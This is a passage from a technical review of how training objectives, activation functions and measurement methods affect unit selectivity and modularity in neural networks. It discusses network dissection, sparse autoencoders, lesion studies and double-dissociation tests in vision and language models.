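$d'$ measures a unit's selectivity for category as the difference between its average response to one category and to all others, divided by the spread of its responses. Unlike the selectivity index, $d'$ does not change when a constant is added to the unit's activity. The latent units of the pure classifier were clearly more selective for category than those of the other two networks.

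The combined network was nearly as accurate as the classifier although its units were less selective, so accurate classification didn't depend on highly class-selective units. Christensen and Zylberberg cite earlier work in which a penalty on class selectivity made units much less selective without a comparable loss of accuracy. A readout can combine many weakly selective units, so its accuracy is weak evidence about any single unit.

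The loss for the combined network may have favoured reconstruction. It was the sum of the cross-entropy and the squared errors of all $112 \times 112 = 12{,}544$ pixels. An average squared error of 0.01 per pixel adds about 125 to this sum, whereas guessing among ten categories adds 2.3. A larger loss term doesn't necessarily have more influence on the network's weights, but a different balance between the two terms could well have produced more selective units. Only one balance was tested here, whereas Rathjens and Wiskott tested twelve.

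The results for position and rotation were less expected. In the reconstruction and combined networks, sensitivity to position rose from layer to layer. In the classifier, it dropped from the last convolutional layer to the latent units, as expected of a network that can discard position. But the classifier's latent units were more selective for rotation than those of the other networks, even though its labels did not depend on rotation.

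Lindsey and Issa (2024) note in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* that training on object identity alone does not constrain how a network encodes other information. A classifier can discard an object's rotation, encode it separately from identity, or mix the two. High average selectivity for both category and rotation does not show whether the same units encode both or different units encode each.

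For position and rotation, the study used the absolute correlation between a unit's response and the property, which favors graded units. A unit that responds steadily more as an object moves to the right scores 1, while a unit that fires only when the object is in the middle scores about 0, even though it is more specific. A mixed unit can also score well. For example, one that adds equal amounts of horizontal and vertical position has a correlation of 0.71 with each. The study therefore measured specificity for category and graded tuning for position and rotation, but it did not measure modularity for either.

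For the comparison with the brain, Christensen and Zylberberg used recordings from two macaques, with 128 neurons in area V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage of the ventral stream. They used canonical correlation analysis to find weighted sums of network units that correlated with weighted sums of neurons. For each area, the table gives the average of the ten highest correlations in the layer that matched it best.

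| Training objective | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.21 | 0.240 |
| Reconstruct | 0.239 | 0.262 |
| Both | 0.245 | 0.265 |

Reconstruction improved the match more than adding classification to reconstruction did. All the differences were statistically significant, but the tests compared 15 random selections of units from the networks rather than repeated training runs, so the small gap between the last two rows may not be robust. Like CKA, canonical correlation analysis cannot tell a modular layer from a rotated version of it.

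## Evidence from large trained networks: unit responses and lesions

Most of the controlled experiments used small networks and data whose factors the experimenters had chosen. Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind photographs or ordinary text, so researchers instead study large networks by recording which inputs activate a unit, or by lesioning groups of units and testing which abilities decline.

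### Object detectors and texture detectors

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared single units across many training objectives. They assembled images with detailed labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit in a convolutional layer, they set a threshold that the unit's activity exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations. They then compared the region above the threshold, $M$, with the region that shows a given concept, $L$:

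$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|} .$$

The sums run over the images, and IoU stands for intersection over union. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if their IoU is above 0.04. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, which Zhou and colleagues call the number of unique detectors.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal area need to overlap by only about 8% to meet it. The method also uses only a unit's strongest responses and assigns each unit a single concept, so it measures a kind of specificity rather than modularity. One unit in the study responded to both white ellipsoids and jets but could count for only one concept.

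Networks trained to classify scenes had the most unique detectors, including many for objects. Zhou and colleagues compared them with twelve self-supervised networks, whose training targets come from the data instead of human labels. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Three of the twelve tasks resemble reconstruction: colouring grey images, filling in a missing region, and predicting some colour channels from others. The network that coloured grey images had almost no colour detectors because its inputs contained no colour. Networks that solved jigsaw puzzles or predicted the sound that goes with a picture developed some detectors for objects and their parts.

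These results fit the guess that labels make units specialise. However, the lack of object detectors shows only that the units represented different things, because a texture detector can be just as specific as an object detector.

### Other influences on the same count

The networks differed in their training data as well as their objectives, since some of the self-supervised ones learned from video and the classifiers learned from photographs. Zhou and colleagues' other results show how much the count can change even among classifiers.

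| Change to the classifier | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|
| Scene photographs and labels instead of object photographs and labels | More unique detectors |
| A deep residual network instead of AlexNet, an older and shallower one | More unique detectors |
| Three times as many units in the last convolutional layer | More unique detectors, at similar accuracy |
| Batch normalisation | Far fewer unique detectors |
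| No dropout (dropout silences random units during training) | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |

When two networks differ in data, architecture and objective, any of the three could explain a difference in their units. Observing more networks doesn't help if the three always change together. To isolate the effect of the objective, at least some of the networks must share the data and architecture but differ in the objective.

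Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the detectors depended on the choice of axes. Randomly rotating the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. When they retrained the later layers, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones.

Classification accuracy did not favour the original axes, as the two lines of algebra predict, but the axes that training produced matched human concepts unusually well. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation reduces this match because it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training.

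### The same photographs with and without labels

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *UniMoCo*, trained 50-layer residual networks (ResNet-50) on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of them. They used a contrastive loss, which trains a network to recognise an altered copy of an image among stored representations of other images. When labels were available, other images of the same class also counted as matches.

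The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend with the share of labels and was highest at 10%. The total number of units that detected a concept rose with the share of labels, but the contrastive network trained without labels had more such units than an ordinary cross-entropy classifier trained with all the labels. Dai and colleagues conclude that labels are not critical for interpretable units.

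Labels made class information easier to read out linearly from the layer as a whole, but they did not consistently increase the variety of concepts that single units detected. A linear readout classified 71.1% of test images correctly without labels and 76.4% with all of them, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary classifier.

This is a better test of labels than the 2017 comparison, but it does not test reconstruction. Dai and colleagues point out that the contrastive loss without labels is also a classification loss, in which each stored representation is a class. With 65,536 stored representations and one correct match, identifying the match takes about 16 bits, more than an ImageNet label, but the target is still discrete. The network can also discard anything that the alterations change, which an autoencoder cannot do.

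### What labels do to the shape of a layer

The same limitation applies to *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, 2024), which studied ten ResNet-50s. Three learned from labels, and seven learned without them, by contrastive and related methods. None was trained to reconstruct images.

Kuoch and colleagues showed the networks pictures of 64 objects in varying sizes, positions and rotations. The activity for each category forms a cloud, or manifold, in the layer. They measured how easily a linear readout can separate such clouds with a quantity called capacity, which is approximately

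$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D} ,$$

where $R$ is the cloud's effective radius and $D$ its effective number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, for example, halving the radius from 1 to 0.5 raises the capacity from 0.1 to 0.25.

In the later layers, the clouds of the supervised networks had smaller radii and fewer dimensions, so their capacity was higher. This resembles a mild form of neural collapse, although the pictures were not the ones used in training. The networks trained without labels had larger clouds, but their orientations were more closely aligned. This alignment was associated with lower error when a linear regression predicted continuous properties of the objects.

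Training with labels therefore reduced the variation within a category, which fits the theory of what a classifier must keep. But like CKA, these measures do not change when a layer is rotated, so they cannot show whether single units specialised.

A masked autoencoder would be a more direct test of reconstruction, but neither *UniMoCo* nor this study included one.

### Reconstruction with a limit on active units

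Sparse autoencoders let researchers measure single units under a reconstruction objective. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders to reproduce the internal activity of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text. In the main experiments, they allowed about 20 units to be active for each image and set the rest to zero.

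The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. A separate image network computes the similarity of each pair of images, and the score is the average, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. In a study, 71 participants judged which of two units had the more coherent set of images, and their judgments agreed with the score 79% of the time.

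| Layer | Score of the best unit |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP units | 0.01 |
| Sparse autoencoder of the same width | 0.57 to 0.86, depending on its type and the CLIP layer |
| Sparse autoencoder 64 times as wide | 1.00 |

Judging a layer by its best unit makes it look better than it is, particularly when the layer is very wide and a unit might respond to only a few nearly identical pictures. But at the same width, about 90% of the autoencoder's units scored better than the original units.

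Among autoencoders trained to reconstruct the same continuous activity from CLIP, those with stricter limits on the number of active units generally had higher monosemanticity scores but reconstructed the activity less accurately. The autoencoder explained 74.9% of the variance in CLIP's activity with 50 active units, but only 31.3% with one. Units could therefore become highly specific under a reconstruction objective, and their degree of specificity depended on the limit.

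The score does not measure modularity, since a unit that fires only for red squares would do well on it. These autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of CLIP, which had already learned to represent many concepts. The result therefore does not show that a sparse autoencoder trained on pixels would find the same concepts.

Pach and colleagues also found that changing a single unit can push a model's answers towards that unit's concept. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and fixed one of the autoencoder's units at a high value. They then asked the model to say in one word what a blank white image showed. On a measure of similarity between words and images, the answers scored 0.259 against the pictures that normally activate the unit, compared with 0.212 without the intervention. Correct pairs of pictures and class names scored 0.283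 on the same measure, and random pairs scored 0.185.

### Category units that arise without labels

Lesions test the opposite case, in which a unit can no longer contribute. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) lesioned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet without labels. The training method, Barlow Twins, makes a network's outputs similar for altered copies of an image while keeping the output units as independent as possible. It has no discrete target, but Prince and colleagues argue that it acts much like a contrastive loss.

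They searched the network for units that responded more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other pictures. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of the units preferred one of these four categories. In an untrained network, 14.6% did, but their preferences were weaker and did not generalize to a second set of pictures. AlexNets trained with another contrastive method or with ImageNet labels also developed selective units, so labels were not necessary to produce them.

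"Selective" is a fairly loose term here. One of the tests Prince and colleagues used requires a unit's average response to its preferred category to be at least twice its average response to each of the others. A unit that averages 2 for faces and 1 for every other category passes, but its selectivity index is only 0.33.

For the lesions, they trained a linear readout on the network's final features to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then set all face-selective units throughout the network to zero and measured the change in accuracy for each class. They did the same for the other three groups.

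Removing the face-selective units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten classes it affected most. Accuracy here is how often the right class was among the readout's top five. Removing the scene-selective units raised accuracy on those ten classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the classes with one set of images and measured the drop in accuracy with another, so selection alone can't explain the size of the effect.

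Removing a group of units tended to reduce accuracy more for classes that normally activated the group strongly, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activity and change in accuracy. This correlation almost disappeared when the researchers removed the same number of random units instead.

The lesions also showed that the units had functions the original test pictures had not revealed. ImageNet has no face class, and removing the face-selective units mainly affected recognition of several dog breeds and of objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts. Removing the word-selective units impaired recognition of insects and padlocks. The labels "face units" and "word units" therefore describe the units' responses to a small set of pictures better than their function in the network.

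### Selective units that a network can do without

However, selective units are not always important. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied four ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 groups of equal size by selectivity (the difference between a unit's average responses to that class and to other classes) and by average activity over all images.

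For each group, they first trained a linear probe to identify the class from the group's activity. They then silenced the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

The most accurate probes used units that responded much more, or much less, to the class than to other images, but silencing the units that responded less did not impair recognition of the class. Silencing groups that were both highly selective for the class and highly active caused the largest losses, while silencing many other selective groups had little effect. In one layer of AlexNet, silencing a highly selective and active group lowered the correct answer "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. For the junco, a small bird, the drop never exceeded 60 places in any layer.

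The lesion method may account for part of the effect of activity. Setting a unit to zero changes the input to the next layer more if the unit's usual activity is 10 than if it is 0.1. Replacing each unit's activity with its average would have removed its information while disturbing the network less. Even so, the results show that a readout can decode class information from units whose removal hardly affects the network.

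This affects comparisons between objectives. If a classifier has more class-selective units than an autoencoder, it doesn't follow that the classifier depends on them.

### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists use a stricter test, called double dissociation, to show that two functions are separate. Damage to one part must impair the first function but spare the second, and damage to another part must do the reverse. A single lesion is less informative, since it may impair one task more than the other only because that task is harder.

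Saha and colleagues apply this test to directions of activity as well as to units. They multiply a layer's activity $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_{\text{res}}) .$$

They train $Q$ so that a linear readout can perform task A from the first block alone and task B from the second. The third block holds the rest. To lesion task A, they set $z_A$ to zero, convert the result back into unit activity with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network continue. In a recurrent network, they repeat this at every time step.

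The type of matrix determines the kind of modularity they test for:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so it can separate the tasks only if different units serve them.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the layer, so it can also find perpendicular directions that mix many units.
- An invertible matrix can stretch and skew the layer as well, so the directions need not be perpendicular. Saha and colleagues limit how strongly it can distort the layer.

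They combine the effects of the two lesions in a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(\Delta'_A, \Delta'_B)\big) .$$

Here $\Delta_A$ is the loss of accuracy on task A from removing its own block, and $\Delta'_A$ is the loss from removing the other task's block.

Ten recurrent networks were trained to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. The average accuracies with an invertible matrix were as follows.

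| Lesion | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion block | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour block | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remaining block | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The two tasks lost 0.364 and 0.314 in accuracy when their own blocks were removed, and at most 0.036 when the other task's block was removed. The index for these averages is therefore $0.314 - 0.036 \approx 0.28$. Each question has two answers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37. The separation was incomplete, because both tasks also relied on the remaining block (last row).

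Reordering or rotating the units of these networks gave an index near zero. The two tasks used different directions, but those directions were neither single units nor perpendicular to each other.

### The same loss with two activation functions

Saha and colleagues' other set of recurrent networks provides more direct evidence about objectives. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report the direction of the stronger of two stimuli. According to earlier work, these two tasks share little processing.

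The networks encoded a direction in a ring of 32 output units, and the target was a smooth bump of activity centred on the correct direction. Training minimised the squared error between the output and this target, so the objective was continuous. Unlike reconstruction, it allowed the networks to discard any part of the input that did not affect the response.

Some networks had softplus units and others had tanh units. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, is a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive and has no upper limit. Tanh ranges from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends. Both kinds of network reached more than 95% accuracy on every task.

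To find specialised units, the researchers compared how much each unit's activity varied during the two tasks:

$$\text{FTV} = \frac{\text{Var}_A - \text{Var}_B}{\text{Var}_A + \text{Var}_B} .$$

They counted a unit as specialised if this fractional task variance was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other.

| | Softplus units | Tanh units |
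|---|---|---|
| Specialised units | 74% | 30% |
| Dissociation index, lesioning single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Dissociation index, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Dissociation index, after an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Lesioning separate groups of units produced a clear double dissociation in networks with softplus units but none in networks with tanh units, where even a learned reordering of the units raised the index only to 0.08. The tanh networks had still separated the tasks to some extent, but along directions that mixed many units.

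Both kinds of network had the same tasks and squared-error loss, so a continuous objective was compatible with either result. The difference in unit-level modularity came from the activation function, which agrees with the theory that a constraint on each unit makes some axes better than others.

It's less clear which property of the activation function matters. Unlike tanh, softplus is always positive and doesn't level off at high activity. Earlier experiments on a larger set of these tasks included rectified tanh, which is never negative but does level off. Most networks with rectified tanh formed as few clusters of units as those with ordinary tanh, while most with softplus or ReLU formed more than five, so non-negativity alone was not enough to produce more clusters. Penalties on the absolute size of weights or activity had less influence than the activation function.

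The lesions may exaggerate the difference a little, because setting a unit to zero puts a softplus unit at the bottom of its range but a tanh unit in the middle. But the share of specialised units, which does not depend on lesions, was also much lower with tanh.

Saha and colleagues trained the motion and colour networks, which also had tanh units, with cross-entropy to choose between two answers. Single units in these networks showed no double dissociation either, so tanh networks lacked unit-level modularity under both squared error and cross-entropy. The tasks also differed, and the comparison is incomplete because no cross-entropy network had softplus units.

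### Could the method create the separation?

Saha and colleagues tested in several ways whether a flexible enough matrix could split any layer in two. In the test on the motion and colour networks, learned invertible maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the layer by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

The method also failed, as it should, on two pairs of tasks that required the same comparison of two stimuli. In one pair, only one task had a delay between the stimuli. In the other, only one task had a context signal. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs was at most 0.052 in the softplus networks and 0.002 in the tanh networks.

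A further test shows why lesions are necessary. In each motion and colour network, the researchers found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion and the one that best predicted colour. Linear regression recovered about three quarters of the variance in each quantity, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. As with Hayne and colleagues' probes, information was easy to read from activity that the network did not need.

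If a layer encodes two factors linearly along different directions, some invertible map will always put them in separate blocks, even if every unit mixes both. Finding such a map is therefore mostly evidence that the factors are explicit in the layer. The lesion test is stricter because the network must also lose one ability and keep the other.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

For large pretrained networks, Saha and colleagues tested which information each block contained but did not lesion the blocks. With vision models, they tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style, using a test set that combined 100 scenes with 100 styles. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style. The table shows the ratio of same-style neighbours in the style block to those in the content block, where 1 means no separation.

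| Model | Reordered units | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base, a vision transformer | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| ViT-Small, a standard vision transformer | 0.9 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| DINO ViT-Small, trained without labels | 2.1 | 6.5 | 14.2 |

Single units hardly separated the two properties in Swin-Base and ViT-Small, but combinations of units did. DINO's units separated style somewhat better than those of the standard model of the same size, and this also held for the larger ViT-Base models. This is weak evidence against the idea that units specialise because of labels, although the two models' training may have differed in other ways.

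In the ResNet family, however, none of the maps separated style well. Some of the invertible maps also stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, so a separation at that level may depend on very small differences in activity. When the researchers shuffled the labels for content and style, the ratios for Swin-Base fell to about 1. The method also failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's identity, which is the correct result because the content determines the digit.

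For language models, they tried to separate grammar from meaning. The grammar block was meant to identify sentences with the same grammatical form but different words, and the meaning block was meant to identify paraphrases. The grammar score was the difference between the two blocks' accuracy at finding sentences with matching grammar, divided by the grammar block's accuracy. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), this score was 0.00 after reordering the units, 0.85 after a rotation and 0.95 after an invertible map. The corresponding scores for meaning were 0.00, 0.48 and 0.79. Single units separated grammar from meaning slightly better in the smaller Pythia 410M, with scores of 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning.

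Training GPT-2 to predict a discrete target, the next token, therefore did not produce separate units for grammar and meaning. These tests show where information can be found, but only lesions could show whether the models use the two blocks for different purposes.

### Grouping units by their inputs or by their effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped units by similarity instead of choosing two functions in advance. In simple fully connected networks, they scored the similarity of every pair of units in a layer and searched for groups whose units were similar to each other but different from those in other groups.

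They defined similarity in two main ways. Upstream measures compare how units respond to inputs, for example through the covariance of their activity. Downstream measures compare how changes in the units affect the output or the loss. In either case, the modularity of a division into groups is

$$Q = \sum_c \left( w_{cc} - w_c^2 \right) ,$$

where $w_{cc}$ is the share of all pairwise similarity that lies within group $c$, and $w_c$ is the share that involves the group's units at all, with similarity between two groups divided equally between them. This $Q$ is a number and has nothing to do with the matrix in the lesion experiments. If a layer has two equally strong groups with no similarity between them, then $Q = 2(0.5 - 0.25) = 0.5$. Putting all units into one group always gives 0.

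Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about the groups, as did downstream measures, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. This can happen when, for example, one unit responds to cats and another to dogs, but both raise the score for "animal". The units then respond differently to images but have the same effect on the output.

Scores such as CInfoM and DCI disentanglement are upstream measures because they relate units to factors in the input, while lesions measure downstream effects. Researchers comparing an autoencoder with a classifier would need to apply both kinds of measure to both networks. If they used only upstream scores for the autoencoder and only lesions for the classifier, a difference between the networks could come from the choice of measure alone.

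Lange and colleagues also found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while penalties on the weights had smaller effects. Dropout acts on individual units, so this is another case where such a training method changed how a layer was organised.

The pattern of connections can also be misleading. Lange and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Béna and Goodman, which found that even extremely sparse connections between two parts of a network do not guarantee that the parts perform separate functions. A few connections can carry enough information for both parts to work on the same problem. The wiring alone rules this out only if no path links one part to the other's inputs.
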